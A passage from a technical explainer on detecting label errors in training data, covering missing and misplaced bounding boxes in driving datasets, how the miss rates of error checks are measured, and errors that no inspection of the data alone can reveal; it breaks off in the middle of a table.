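A builder can test for this kind of ambiguity by showing annotators only what the classifier will receive, and then everything known about the case. If they disagree at first but agree once they have the full record, the chosen input leaves out information they needed. For the dark shape eighty metres away, the full record might be the next two seconds of video, which show a woman pushing a bicycle. Giving the classifier several frames could resolve many such cases, provided the car already has those frames when it must decide whether to brake. At GE Aerospace,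 the repair descriptions produced the best score of the three texts, but they arrive too late to help decide which part to order.

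## How are missing and misplaced labels found in driving images?

The classifier in the earlier examples receives ready-made cut-outs, but a car's camera records whole street scenes, so an object detector has to find the objects as well as classify them. Annotators therefore draw a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object and give the box a class. They can choose the wrong class, as with cut-outs, but they can also put the box in the wrong place or overlook the object.

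The usual measure of agreement between two boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a pedestrian exactly fills a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high. If the annotator's box is the right size but 10 pixels too far to the right, the two boxes share 3,000 of the 5,000 pixels they cover, an IoU of 0.6. If it is 20 pixels too far, the IoU is 0.33, and at 35 pixels it is 0.07.

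Missing boxes are hard to find because the checks described so far score recorded labels, and an overlooked object has none. They also harm training. A detector proposes many regions that might contain objects, and training treats any region that overlaps no annotated box as background. Suppose one region shows an unlabelled pedestrian, and the detector gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 and "background" 0.1. The cross-entropy is −log 0.1 = 2.30, whereas with the correct label it would have been 0.11. Training then lowers the detector's pedestrian score for a region that does contain a pedestrian.

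A few scattered omissions may do little damage. In *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, Schubert, Kahl and colleagues (2023) changed 20% of the training labels in BDD100k, a set of driving images. A quarter of those changes were deletions. The detectors' accuracy fell by at most 3.9 percentage points. Omissions, like wrong labels, are likely to do more harm when they are concentrated, for example when annotators skip everyone beyond a certain distance.

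### Inspecting the detector's loss

Loss inspection works with two-stage detectors. The first stage proposes regions and scores how likely each is to contain an object, and the second chooses a class and adjusts the box. Each stage has a loss for classification and a loss for box position. For each proposed region, the method calculates these four losses against the recorded labels, then ranks the regions by the total. It also adds every recorded box to the proposals, in case the detector proposed nothing there.

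| Label error | Loss that rises |
|---|---|
| Missing box | First-stage classification, because the detector sees an object where no label exists |
| Box around background | Classification in both stages |
| Wrong class | Second-stage classification |
| Misplaced box | Box position in both stages |

Schubert and colleagues prove that the loss separates right from wrong class labels if annotators' mistakes are random and the model has learned how often they occur. If there are C classes and a share p of the labels are wrong, the loss is about −log(1 − p) for a right label and −log(p/(C − 1)) for a wrong one. For four classes and 10% wrong labels, the losses are about 0.11 and 3.40. The proof does not cover missing or misplaced boxes.

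The researchers tested all four kinds of error on BDD100k, using only clear daytime images. When the detector was trained on the original labels, the method reached an AUC of 96.3% and a best F1 of 56.6%. When the training labels also contained 20% errors, the AUC fell to 92.2% and the best F1 to 36.0%. The second test is closer to a builder's situation, because a builder with clean labels would not need the check.

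They then reviewed the 200 regions with the highest loss in each of several datasets with real errors. In the KITTI street scenes they found 96 errors, none of which was a missing box. Seventy-five were boxes around nothing visible, typically where an object had passed behind a bus and kept its label for several frames. Results on the everyday photographs in VOC suggest why no missing boxes appeared. Recorded boxes that the detector takes for background have such high losses that they fill the top of the list. The first 200 regions in VOC contained no missing boxes, but after the researchers excluded regions that overlapped a recorded box, the new top 200 contained 175. Finding overlooked pedestrians therefore needs a separate search.

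### Comparing predicted boxes with recorded ones

Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller (2023), in *ObjectLab*, compare the boxes that a detector predicts with those that annotators drew. Any kind of detector will do, and five-fold cross-validation supplies out-of-sample predictions. The similarity of two boxes is

similarity = 0.9 × IoU + 0.1 × exp(−d/0.1)

where d is the distance between the boxes' corner coordinates, on a scale where the image has width and height 1. The second term ranks pairs of boxes that do not overlap at all. ObjectLab then calculates three kinds of quality score, each between 0 and 1:

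- *Badly located:* the similarity between a recorded box and the nearest overlapping prediction of the same class. If there is no such prediction, the box gets the best score.
- *Swapped:* one minus the similarity between a recorded box and the closest prediction of a different class, counting only predictions with a confidence above 0.95.
- *Overlooked:* a score for each prediction with a confidence above 0.95, which is low if no recorded box of the same class lies nearby.

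To score a whole image, the method takes a weighted average of the box scores of each kind, then the geometric mean of the three averages. A box with score q has a weight proportional to exp(1 − q), so low scores count more. Two boxes that score 0.9 and one that scores 0.1 have a weighted average of 0.48, compared with a plain average of 0.63. In a crowded street with 19 boxes at 0.9 and one at 0.1, the weighted average is 0.82, not much below the 0.9 it would be without the bad box. One misplaced pedestrian is therefore easier to miss in a busy scene. The confidence threshold is another weakness for safety work, because an overlooked person whom the detector recognises with a confidence of 0.7 does not affect the "overlooked" score.

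Detectors can also be confident and wrong. Schubert, Kahl and Rottmann (2020), in *MetaDetect*, train a second model to estimate whether a predicted box is correct, using measurements calculated from the detector's output. They designed it to give more reliable confidence estimates, but it can also expose label errors. A builder takes the predictions that match no recorded box and ranks them by the second model's estimate. Where the estimate is high, the annotators may have overlooked an object.

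However, the recorded boxes determine which predictions the second model learns to treat as correct. If annotators routinely leave out people on scooters, the model learns to give a low rank to predictions that find them.

### Following objects over time

A moving car records many views of an object, so a check can use more than a single image. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system that uses these views in data from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with pulses of light. A detector predicts three-dimensional boxes, and the system links overlapping boxes in successive frames into tracks. From existing labels, it learns how likely each volume and speed is for each class. It then scores every track for which annotators drew no box in any frame by averaging the logarithms of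 these likelihoods.

In the researchers' example, the detector finds an unlabelled truck in two frames. The likelihoods of its volume in each frame are 0.37 and 0.39, and that of its speed is 0.21, so

score = (ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 = −1.17

A false detection whose size changes erratically might have likelihoods of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, which give a score of −3.84. The truck ranks higher, so an auditor sees it first.

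Kang and colleagues audited one 15-second scene completely and found 24 objects that annotators had never labelled. The system's ten highest-ranked tracks for each class included 18 of them, a recall of 75%, though this comes from a single scene. The system also found a motorcycle close to the car that was visible for less than a second and that an earlier internal audit had missed. In a public dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, 32 of 46 scenes contained label errors, even though a commercial firm had produced the labels.

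Tracking adds evidence that a single picture lacks, since a false detection rarely moves like a real object while keeping the same size. But the score is higher for objects with typical volume and speed. If annotators missed both a person in a wheelchair and a person walking, the wheelchair user may have an unusual volume and speed for a pedestrian and would then rank lower.

### Training a model on inserted errors

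Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, train a model directly to find label errors. They start with a dataset they assume to be correct and alter each label with a probability of 20%. An alteration deletes the label, changes its class or adds a label where there is no object, each with equal probability, but never moves a box. An ordinary network first predicts the objects in each image. The error-finding model then receives the image, the altered labels, those predictions and a map of the differences, and learns to mark the alterations.

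On VOC, it found 85.4% of the inserted errors with a precision of 42.4%, whereas loss inspection found 24.3%. The researchers acknowledge that a model has an advantage when it is tested on the same kinds of error it trained on, so they also tested it on real errors. They used a version of Cityscapes, a set of urban street scenes, with a label for every pixel instead of boxes around objects.

| Errors in Cityscapes | Recall | Precision |
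|---|---|---|
| Inserted | 95.8% | 40.2% |
| Real | 70.4% | 6.6% |

The recall measured on real errors is probably an overestimate. The researchers collected the 459 real errors by reviewing the suggestions of their own method and one other, so an error that neither method suggested could not count as a miss. In another experiment, the model found slightly more of the inserted errors, 96.3%, when it was not given the image. It seems to work mainly by judging differences between the labels and the other network's predictions, so it would probably miss an object that both the annotators and that network overlooked.

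### Annotating the street scenes again

To measure recall properly, somebody has to look for the errors without relying on the methods under test. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, the 2026 study that supplied the earlier examples of soft labels, Penquitt and colleagues paid for 5,000 hours of new annotation on four datasets, including KITTI and Cityscapes. They divided the work into stages:

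1. For each class, annotators put a point on every object that might belong to it, including doubtful ones. Three annotators in turn see the points already placed and add any that are missing.
2. An annotator draws a tight box around each point, and a second one checks or corrects it.
3. At least 11 people vote on the class of each box, which gives its soft label. They see a suggested class, which can bias their answers. Ambiguous objects receive further votes, up to 44 in all.
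4. Experts remove duplicate boxes, and the researchers adjust the votes for the bias.

Experts also looked for objects still unlabelled after the second stage. The researchers kept the original boxes in the Cityscapes training images and asked annotators only to add boxes for missing objects. They annotated the 500 Cityscapes validation images and all the KITTI images from scratch.

| Dataset | Original objects | New count | Change | Missing boxes | Misplaced boxes | Wrong classes |
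|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | +60.0% | 22,710 | 7,167 | 1,026 |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | +5.1% | 5,249 | 2,385 | 85 |

A new box counts as missing from the original labels if its IoU with every original box is at most 0.1, and as misplaced if its highest IoU is between 0.1 and 0.5. By this rule, the pedestrian's box in the opening example is acceptable when it is 10 pixels off and misplaced at 20. At 35 pixels, the pedestrian counts as having no box. The rule can also misclassify errors in crowds. If annotators labelled only one of two people walking side by side, the second person's box may overlap the first's enough to count as misplaced rather than missing.

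Missing boxes were the most common error in all four datasets, but in KITTI this result depends on the "Don't Care" regions, which contain 16,060 of the 22,710 missing boxes. KITTI's makers deliberately left objects in these regions unlabelled, whereas the new annotators labelled everything. Outside these regions, missing and misplaced boxes were about equally common (6,650 and 6,698). Among objects at least 40 pixels high whose class had at least 80% of the vote, misplaced boxes outnumbered missing ones by 2,112 to 397.

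The Cityscapes total also overstates the share of missing boxes, because annotators could only add objects in most images. In the validation images, which they annotated from scratch, 1,242 boxes were missing and 1,255 were misplaced. Bicycles account for about two thirds of the dataset's net increase in boxes. Cityscapes sometimes uses one label for a group of bicycles, and the comparison excluded these labels, so some of the "missing" bicycles already had a group label. A builder needs to know which objects annotators were instructed to ignore before counting an unlabelled object as an error.

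Detectors can learn such conventions. One detector trained on the original KITTI labels had an average precision of 78.5% when tested against those labels and 27.3% against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that takes class names as text and was not trained on KITTI's labels, scored 29.2% against the original labels and 39.4% against the new ones. Average precision here also rewards accurate box positions. These results fit the expectation that training on incomplete labels teaches a detector to leave some objects out, although the new labels also differ from KITTI's in other ways.

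The new labels also miss some objects. When experts examined samples of the images, they found that the original KITTI labels had missed 41.5% of visible objects and the new ones had missed 11.6%. In the Cityscapes validation images, the original labels had missed 11.1% and the new ones 3.8%.

### How many real errors the methods find

Penquitt and colleagues used the differences between the old and new labels to test three of the methods above against a simple alternative. The alternative takes a detector's predicted boxes that match no recorded box and ranks them by the detector's confidence. The predictions came from Grounding DINO, except for loss inspection, which needs a two-stage detector and used Cascade R-CNN. A suggestion counted as correct if its IoU with a real error was at least 0.1.

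The table gives recall first and precision second. "Clear errors" are errors where the object is at least 40 pixels high and its class received at least 80% of the vote.

| Method | Cityscapes, all errors | Cityscapes, clear errors | KITTI, all errors | KITTI, clear errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector confidence | 43.8% / 28.1% | 47.4% / 20.6% | 62.3% / 56.6% | 48.8% / 20.4% |
| Loss inspection | 41.5% / 18.9% | 36.0% / 10.6% | 24.8% / 21.3% | 14.5% / 4.8% |
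| ObjectLab | 38.8% / 24.0% | 41.7% / 17.3% | 33.5% / 41.0% | 27.7% / 23.4% |
| MetaDetect | 33.5% / 24.1% | 34.6% / 21.2% | 15.9% / 51.2% | 47.6% / 35.6% |

Plain confidence did best on Cityscapes. For every 1,000 real errors, it would find about 438 and miss 562, and reviewers would also have to reject about 1,120 false alarms. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-off that gave each method its best F1, which they could do only because they already knew the errors. Confidence had a higher recall on KITTI, but that test includes the objects in "Don't Care" regions, so it is weak evidence about ordinary oversights.

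The methods performed much better on inserted errors than on real ones. This may be partly because random deletion removes many large, obvious objects, which a detector easily finds again, while human annotators mostly overlook small or hidden ones. Size does not fully explain the difference, because leaving out the small and doubtful objects on Cityscapes raised the recall of the confidence ranking by less than four percentage points.

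Precision fell in most of the tests on clear errors, partly because a suggestion that pointed to a small but real error now counted as a false alarm. The order of the methods also changed on KITTI. Per 1,000 clear errors, MetaDetect would find about 476 with 860 false alarms, while the confidence ranking would find 488 with 1,900. MetaDetect would therefore spare reviewers more than 1,000 needless checks while finding almost as many errors. The mix of errors may partly explain the change in order, since missing boxes make up 73% of all the KITTI errors but only 27% of the clear ones.

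MetaDetect's advantage also depended on the detector. With Grounding DINO, its F1 on clear KITTI errors was 40.7%, compared with 28.8% for the confidence ranking. When the researchers repeated the test with Cascade R-CNN for every method, the scores were 20.5% and 20.2%. Using the same detector also narrowed the gap between loss inspection and the other methods on the full set of KITTI errors, so loss inspection's poor results were partly due to Cascade R-CNN. ObjectLab was at a disadvantage because it scores whole images, and the researchers had to combine its score with the detector's confidence to rank single boxes.

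A detector also limits what any ranking of its predictions can find. If reviewers had examined every Grounding DINO prediction that matched no recorded box in Cityscapes, they would have found 99.6% of the errors, but with about 65 false alarms per error. With so many boxes and such a low overlap threshold, some predictions may have matched errors by chance. With Cascade R-CNN, reviewers would have found 79.2%, and no ranking could have recovered the rest. A builder should therefore test whether the detector proposes a box for nearly every person in a few hundred carefully annotated images before comparing ways to rank the boxes.

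## How often do the checks miss real label errors?

The best ranking of unmatched boxes missed 56% of the real errors in Cityscapes. Researchers could measure this only because annotators had relabelled the street scenes. Published miss rates for classifiers also depend on how researchers determined which labels were wrong. They can insert the errors themselves, have people review the labels that a check flagged, or have people review every label.

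### What each kind of test can measure

In the earlier example, 300 of the 10,000 cut-outs have wrong labels. A check flags 500 cut-outs, and 210 of those have wrong labels.

| Test | Labels people review | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert synthetic errors | 0 | Usually somewhat too low | For the inserted errors only |
| Review the flags | 500 | Yes | No |
| Review the flags and 1,000 other labels | 1,500 | Yes | Rough estimate |
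| Review everything | 10,000 | Yes | Yes |

Researchers who insert errors know which labels they changed, so they can count the misses without anyone reviewing the images. The result applies to real errors only if the check finds them as easily as inserted ones. The dataset may also contain real errors that nobody knows about, as Goswami, Sanil and colleagues point out in *AQuA* (2023), a benchmark of checks for label errors. If the check flags one of those, the researchers count it as a false alarm.

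Reviewing only the flagged labels gives a precision of 42% (210/500) but no estimate of recall, because nobody has checked the other 9,500 labels. If 2,790 of those were wrong instead of 90, recall would be 7% instead of 70%, but the reviewers would see the same 500 cut-outs and report the same precision.

Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged labels gives a rough estimate of how many errors the checks missed. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 of them and find nine wrong. That suggests about 86 errors among all 9,500 unflagged labels. If the checks caught 210 errors, the miss rate is 86/(86 + 210), or 29%. Because the sample contained only nine errors, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is wide, from about 16% to 44%.

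Reviewing every label measures both the precision and the recall of a check, to the extent that the reviewers are right. It also takes the most work, and a builder who can do it has little need for a check because the review already finds the errors.

### Reviewing the flags: ten test sets in 2021

The best-known review of flags is the 2021 study by Northcutt and colleagues, who ran confident learning on ten benchmark datasets. Five online workers then compared each flagged example with typical examples of the recorded class and of the class the model preferred, and said whether it showed the first class, the second, both or neither. For the two largest datasets, QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, the workers saw only a random sample of the flags. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers chose the recorded class alone, so an answer of "both" did not count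 in the label's favour.

| Dataset | Flags reviewed | Confirmed wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 2,360 | 458 | 19% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2,235 | 585 | 26% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 55% |
| Amazon Reviews (product reviews) | 1,000 | 732 | 73% |
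| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 93 | 82 | 88% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 275 | 90% |

On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags. Not all of the confirmed cases are plain mistakes. Of the 2,916 confirmed cases in ImageNet, a majority of workers preferred the model's class in 1,428, saw both classes in 597 and saw neither in 293. In the other 598, no answer had a majority. Among the film reviews, 552 of the 725 confirmed cases had no majority, so many of them may be ambiguous.

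Northcutt and colleagues estimated from the confirmed cases that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the ten datasets. They called this a lower bound because the workers had seen only flagged examples. To find out how much the check had missed, three of the researchers and an experienced labeller then reviewed one unflagged ImageNet image from each of the 1,000 classes and one flagged image from each of the 934 classes that had any. At least two people judged each image without knowing whether confident learning had flagged it, and the group discussed the 438 images they disagreed on.

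| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the test set | 5,440 | 44,560 |
| Images the experts reviewed | 934 | 1,000 |
| Any problem with the label | 41% | 16% |
| A different label clearly right | 17.7% | 3.2% |

A flagged image was 2.6 times as likely as an unflagged one to have a problem, but there were eight times as many unflagged images. If these rates hold for the whole test set, the check flagged about 2,250 images with problems and missed about 7,130, or 76% of the total. Northcutt and colleagues therefore raised their estimate of ImageNet's error rate from 6% to about 20%.

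That estimate uses a broad definition of an error. In 91 of the 160 unflagged problem images, the experts saw both the recorded class and another one, so the recorded label was incomplete but arguably not wrong. The miss rate is still about 60% if we count only images for which a different label was clearly right. This figure is rough because it depends on just 32 unflagged images, and because the experts took one flagged image from every class even though some classes had many more flags than others.

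Researchers still often report only the precision of their flags. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework*, Al-azzawi, Barney and colleagues (2026) look for faulty transcriptions of handwritten lines in Arabic script. They rank the lines by how far a model's output differs from the recorded transcription, and people check the top-ranked lines. In the best case, 90% of the first 50 lines had errors. This ranking makes good use of reviewers' time, but it doesn't show how many faulty lines ranked too low to be checked.

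### Real errors are harder to find than synthetic ones

Pickler and colleagues measured miss rates on synthetic and real errors. The real errors come from datasets with a second, more reliable set of labels. For CIFAR-10N, three online workers relabelled each CIFAR-10 photograph, and the original labels serve as the correct ones. One version of the dataset uses the majority answer, and another uses a wrong answer wherever at least one worker gave one. Clothing1M and Food-101N contain photographs with labels from the web, and people have checked some of these labels.

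In every case, the share of examples reviewed equals the share that are mislabelled, so a perfect check would miss no errors. The last column shows results for the margin of average probabilities, the method that did well most consistently.

| Dataset | Kind of error | Error rate | Lowest miss rate of any method | Margin of average probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Synthetic, symmetric | 20% | 7.1% | 7.2% |
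| CIFAR-10 | Synthetic, symmetric | 50% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-10N, majority answer | Real | 9% | 23.4% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst answer | Real | 40% | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| Clothing1M | Real | 38% | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Food-101N | Real | 19% | 33.1% | 35.1% |
| Fetal monitoring | Synthetic, symmetric | 20% | 20.9% | 30.6% |

The first four rows use the same photographs and the same type of network. The lowest miss rate was about 7% for symmetric errors and 23% for the workers' majority answers. The lower error rate of the majority answers may explain some of this gap. But the checks also missed errors in the workers' worst answers, 40% of which were wrong, about twice as often as they missed synthetic errors at either error rate.

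A likely reason is that symmetric errors fall on easy and hard images alike, while people make most of their mistakes on hard images, where the model is also unsure. Majority voting probably strengthens this effect. If one of three workers clicks the wrong button, the other two outvote them, so most remaining errors are in images that misled at least two people. Careful annotation can therefore reduce the number of errors but cause the checks to miss a larger share of them.

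The difference between these miss rates changes how many wrong labels a builder should expect to remain after a review. Suppose a builder has 100,000 examples, 9% of them wrongly labelled, and enough money to review 9,000. Reviewers would find about 6,900 of the 9,000 errors at the miss rate for the majority answers. Even if they corrected all of these, about 2,100 wrong labels would remain, or 2.1% of the dataset. A builder who relied on the miss rate for symmetric errors would have expected about 640 to remain.

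The miss rate depends on the review budget. With money for only 5,000 reviews, even a perfect check would leave 4,000 errors, 44% of the total. Pickler and colleagues also tested a larger budget on the majority answers. They set it to the number of examples that a competing method flagged by default. The margin of average probabilities then missed 11% of the errors, which would leave about 1,000 in the builder's dataset.

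The margin of average probabilities missed fewer real label errors than confident learning on three datasets when both methods flagged the same number of examples in each. The number of flags was set by confident learning, which pruned by noise rate and missed 42% of the wrong majority answers in CIFAR-10N, 46% of the errors in Clothing1M and 52% of those in Food-101N. The margin of average probabilities missed 31%, 44% and 27%, respectively.

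### A medical example, and the problem of choosing a method

The lowest miss rate for each dataset is also optimistic because the researchers could identify the best method only after scoring them all. The fetal-monitoring data show how much this can matter. Each record contains measurements of fetal heart rate and contractions, and the classifier assigns it to one of three classes. Randomly changing 20% of the 1,700 training labels made 340 of them wrong.

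The best method, which clusters examples by their training histories, missed about 71 of the 340 errors. But Pickler and colleagues gave it the true error rate, which a hospital would not know. There was also little reason to choose this method in advance, because on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric errors it missed 19% of the errors, while the best method there missed 7%. A builder who chose the margin of average probabilities for its consistency would have missed about 104 of the 340 errors.

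Checks that used only the last epoch did even worse, missing about 45%, because the network had memorised many of the wrong labels. A small reviewed sample can help in choosing a better epoch. With the correct labels for 5% of the records, the last-epoch check's miss rate fell from 47% to 25%. With 10% it fell only to 33%, so on a dataset this small the gain depends heavily on which records are in the sample.

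### When a good score hides the misses

*AQuA* includes two more medical datasets, one of chest X-rays labelled for pneumonia and one of heart rhythms. Goswami and colleagues inserted four kinds of synthetic error into these and other datasets at rates of 2%, 10% and 40%. They compared the area under the margin, confident learning, SimiFeat and CINCER, which asks an expert to relabel each suspicious example and shows them another example that conflicts with it.

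Their main score is a weighted F1, which averages the F1 for finding wrong labels and the F1 for recognising right ones, weighting each by its share of the labels. When most labels are right, a check can score well without finding any errors. If 10% of the labels are wrong and a check flags nothing, its F1 for wrong labels is 0. For right labels, its precision is 90% and its recall is 100%, so its F1 is 94.7%. The weighted score is then 0.9 × 94.7% = 85.3%. By the same calculation, the score is 97.0% when 2% of labels are wrong and 45.0% when 40% are. The average of the three scores is 75.8%.

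The table sets that average beside the published scores for errors spread evenly over the classes.

| Check | Chest X-rays | Heart rhythms |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging nothing (calculated) | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| Area under the margin | 75.2% | 75.6% |
| CINCER | 74.4% | 88.4% |
| SimiFeat | 74.5% | 83.3% |
| Confident learning | 43.2% | 49.7% |

On the X-rays, no check scored higher than one that flags nothing. The area under the margin scored between 75.0% and 76.0% on 15 of the 16 datasets with reported results, so it may have flagged almost nothing in most of these tests. Confident learning scored as low as 43%, which is possible only if it flagged many correct labels, but the score doesn't show how many wrong labels it missed. Goswami and colleagues rank SimiFeat first overall and confident learning last, but a check can rank high by raising few needless flags, even if it misses many errors.

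### Reviewing all 400,000 labels

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, published in October 2026, describes an audit in which people reviewed every label, including those that no check had flagged. RVL-CDIP is a collection of scanned documents from lawsuits against US tobacco companies and has no role in safety. Each document belongs to one of 16 categories, such as letter, memo or invoice.

The collection came without definitions of its categories, so the auditors first wrote some, based on 16,000 of the documents. Seven student volunteers then spent about two years reviewing the collection in batches of 1,000 documents from one category. They marked each document "yes", "no" or "unsure" according to whether it met the definition of its recorded category. The project lead checked every "no" and "unsure" but only a sample of the "yes" answers. On a test sample of 1,500 documents, agreement between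 reviewers was substantial but far from perfect (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The audit may have missed some label errors, since the volunteers knew the recorded category and most "yes" answers had no second reader.

The reviewers found 10.5% of the labels wrong. Of all the documents in the collection, 5.2% fitted none of the 16 categories, 3.8% belonged in a different category, and 1.5% fitted more than one. They were unsure about a further 1%.

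The same group had earlier estimated the error rate from a sample of 16,000 training documents. Excluding documents with several valid labels, the estimate was 8.1%, while the full review found 9.0% in the training documents. The difference is larger than chance would explain. The auditors suggest that people who read a whole category see more borderline cases, and that some patterns are visible only across many documents.

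The auditors then ran confident learning on the 40,000 test documents, using the cleanlab software package's default settings and 11 models trained on the original training labels. By their count, 4,719 test labels, or 11.8%, were wrong or unsure. The table shows five of the models. The last column gives the share of these labels found when reviewers examine the 4,719 most suspicious documents.

| Model | What it uses | Estimated error rate | Wrong labels found, default rule | Wrong labels found, 4,719 reviews |
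|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Image | 6.0% | 22.8% | 38.6% |
| DiT | Image | 3.6% | 15.8% | 40.0% |
| BERT | Text | 5.3% | 22.5% | 35.7% |
| LayoutLM | Text and layout | 4.5% | 20.6% | 34.5% |
| LayoutLMv3 | Image, text and layout | 2.0% | 10.5% | 39.1% |

Confident learning estimated that 2.0% to 6.0% of the labels were wrong, depending on the model, which is a sixth to a half of the true figure. Its default rule missed 77% to 90% of the wrong labels. With the larger budget, it still missed 60% to 65.5%.

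LayoutLMv3 agreed with the recorded labels more often than any other model, yet it gave the lowest estimate and found the fewest errors by default. A model that reproduces recorded labels well can also reproduce the wrong ones. Accuracy alone does not explain how many errors a model finds, since the least accurate of the 11 models also found fewer than most.

Confident learning found 11% to 26% of the 1,166 test documents to which the auditors had assigned a corrected category. That is little better than its result when the count includes documents that fit no category, for which a model has no right answer to predict. The audit did not test other kinds of check. The margin of average probabilities might have missed fewer errors, but any check that learns from the recorded labels would have learned from the same recurring mistakes.

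For example, where a scan was missing, the archive had inserted a page that reads "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE", and most of these pages are labelled "advertisement". The test set has 54 of these pages, 43 of them with that label. All 45 classifiers that the auditors trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54. A check based on such a classifier would find no conflict between the prediction and the label for the 43 wrongly labelled pages. It would find a conflict for the other 11, but the replacement label would be "advertisement", which is also wrong.

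### Where the flags look best

The results by category expose another weakness of reviewing only the flags. These figures are averages over the 11 models, using the default rule.

| Recorded category | Labels wrong or unsure | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 30.7% | 68.5% | 12.3% |
| Handwritten | 12.7% | 70.3% | 16.4% |
| Email | 11.1% | 68.9% | 5.1% |
| Form | 16.5% | 47.7% | 30.1% |
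| Presentation | 6.3% | 29.3% | 40.2% |
| Specification | 3.4% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| Resume | 1.5% | 39.1% | 32.0% |

Confident learning had its highest precision on handwritten documents, emails and letters, but it missed more than 80% of the errors in each category. About 280 of the test documents labelled "email" had wrong or uncertain labels, and it found about 14 of them. Someone who reviewed only the flagged documents would not have seen the missed errors, and would have concluded that the check worked best in these categories.

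Recall was mostly higher in categories with few errors, such as specifications and resumes, though forms were an exception. This fits the idea that the models had learned the common mistakes. Of the documents labelled as letters that reviewers moved to another category, 84% were memos, so the training data would have included many memos labelled as letters.

Two other defects in the collection may have made errors harder to find. About 35% of the test documents have a copy or near copy in the training set, so the predictions for them are not out-of-sample, and the copy may carry the same wrong label. Most pages also bear an identification code from the archive. A classifier that received only features of these codes recognised 96% of the documents labelled "email", so a model can reproduce a recorded category from the code regardless of the page's content. Neither defect explains the pattern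 across categories, though. Specifications have the most copies and resumes have highly recognisable codes, yet recall was above average for both. Builders should still remove near copies before treating predictions as out-of-sample.

The number of flags was also a poor guide to label quality. On the original test set, the default rule flagged 2.2% to 6.6% of documents, depending on the model. After the auditors corrected the labels and retrained the models, it flagged 0.9% to 3.8%. These ranges overlap, so a builder who sees 3% of a dataset flagged cannot tell whether nearly all its labels are right or one in nine is wrong.

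### How far medicine, aviation and driving have measured this

None of the medical studies described so far included a full review like that of RVL-CDIP, so none measured what share of clinicians' own labelling mistakes a check would miss. The errors in the fetal-monitoring records, chest X-rays, heart rhythms and surgical videos were all synthetic. Gröger and colleagues asked medical experts to judge real images, but too few to give a reliable miss rate.

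In aviation, the GE Aerospace engineers also reviewed only the flagged examples. The best evidence comes from driving, where Penquitt and colleagues had street scenes annotated again, but their miss rates are mostly for missing and misplaced bounding boxes rather than wrong classes.

A hospital can estimate the miss rate for its own labels by having specialists review a random sample of the unflagged ones. The ImageNet experts needed 67 seconds per image, including discussion, or about 19 hours for 1,000 images. A medical scan would take longer. The errors that a check misses are often hard cases, so one specialist's opinion may not settle the label.

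## Which errors can no inspection of the data alone reveal?

Specialists who review unflagged labels can correct only the mistakes they recognise. If they learned the same wrong rule as the original annotators, they will confirm the wrong labels, and a model trained on those labels will predict the same wrong labels.

### Two worlds with the same dataset

Suppose a dataset of 20,000 skin lesion scans includes 1,000 scans of one lesion type, all of which annotators have labelled "benign". The labels could be right, or the lesions could be malignant and the annotators could have learned a wrong rule. The lesions look the same in both cases, so the dataset would be identical in every pixel and label.

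A check's only input is the dataset, which is the same in both worlds, so its output is the same too. If it flags the 1,000 scans, it raises 1,000 needless flags in the first world, where the labels are right. If it doesn't, it misses 1,000 errors in the second, where they are wrong. Adding randomness does not help. A check that flags each scan with probability q raises an average of 1,000q needless flags in the first world and misses an average of 1,000(1 − q) errors in the second. These averages always add up to 1,000, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount. More scans of this type would not help either, because the same annotators would label them "benign" in both worlds.

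Learning theorists use the same reasoning to prove that some tasks are impossible. Diochnos presents it as the method of induced distributions in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026). The proof constructs two different rules that produce the same distribution of examples after corruption, so no learner can tell which rule is correct.

Validation labels from the same annotators would share the mistake. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) describes an experiment with artificial systematic errors in up to a quarter of the labels. Validation accuracy stayed high when the training and validation data shared the errors, even though the model's true performance had fallen.

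To find out whether the rule is reliable, the builders need evidence from outside the dataset, such as biopsy results. A random sample of 50 scans has a 92% chance of including at least one lesion of this type, and one malignant result among such lesions would show that the rule is not reliable. The sample has to be random because doctors mostly biopsy lesions that look suspicious, so a hospital's existing biopsy records may contain no lesions of a type that everyone believes is harmless. Where a biopsy would be hard to justify, the builders may be able to get the answer from the patients' later medical records, though this takes longer.

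In some fields a law of nature can supply the missing fact, though no comparable law determines which skin lesions are malignant. Manoj and colleagues audited 112 values that their software had extracted from three papers on electro-optic crystals, whose refractive index changes under a voltage. Comparison with a hand-curated reference showed that 30 were defective. Checks that used no reference values, mostly rules about which values a crystal's symmetry allows, found 21 of the 30.

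The two-world argument does not show how common such errors are. A builder has to judge that from knowledge of the annotators and their training, which also comes from outside the data.

### What each check has to assume

A check can favour one world over the other only if it relies on an assumption about how label errors arise. The table shows the assumptions behind the main families of checks and what happens to each family when the lesions are in fact malignant.

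| Checks based on | Assumption | Result in the second world |
|---|---|---|
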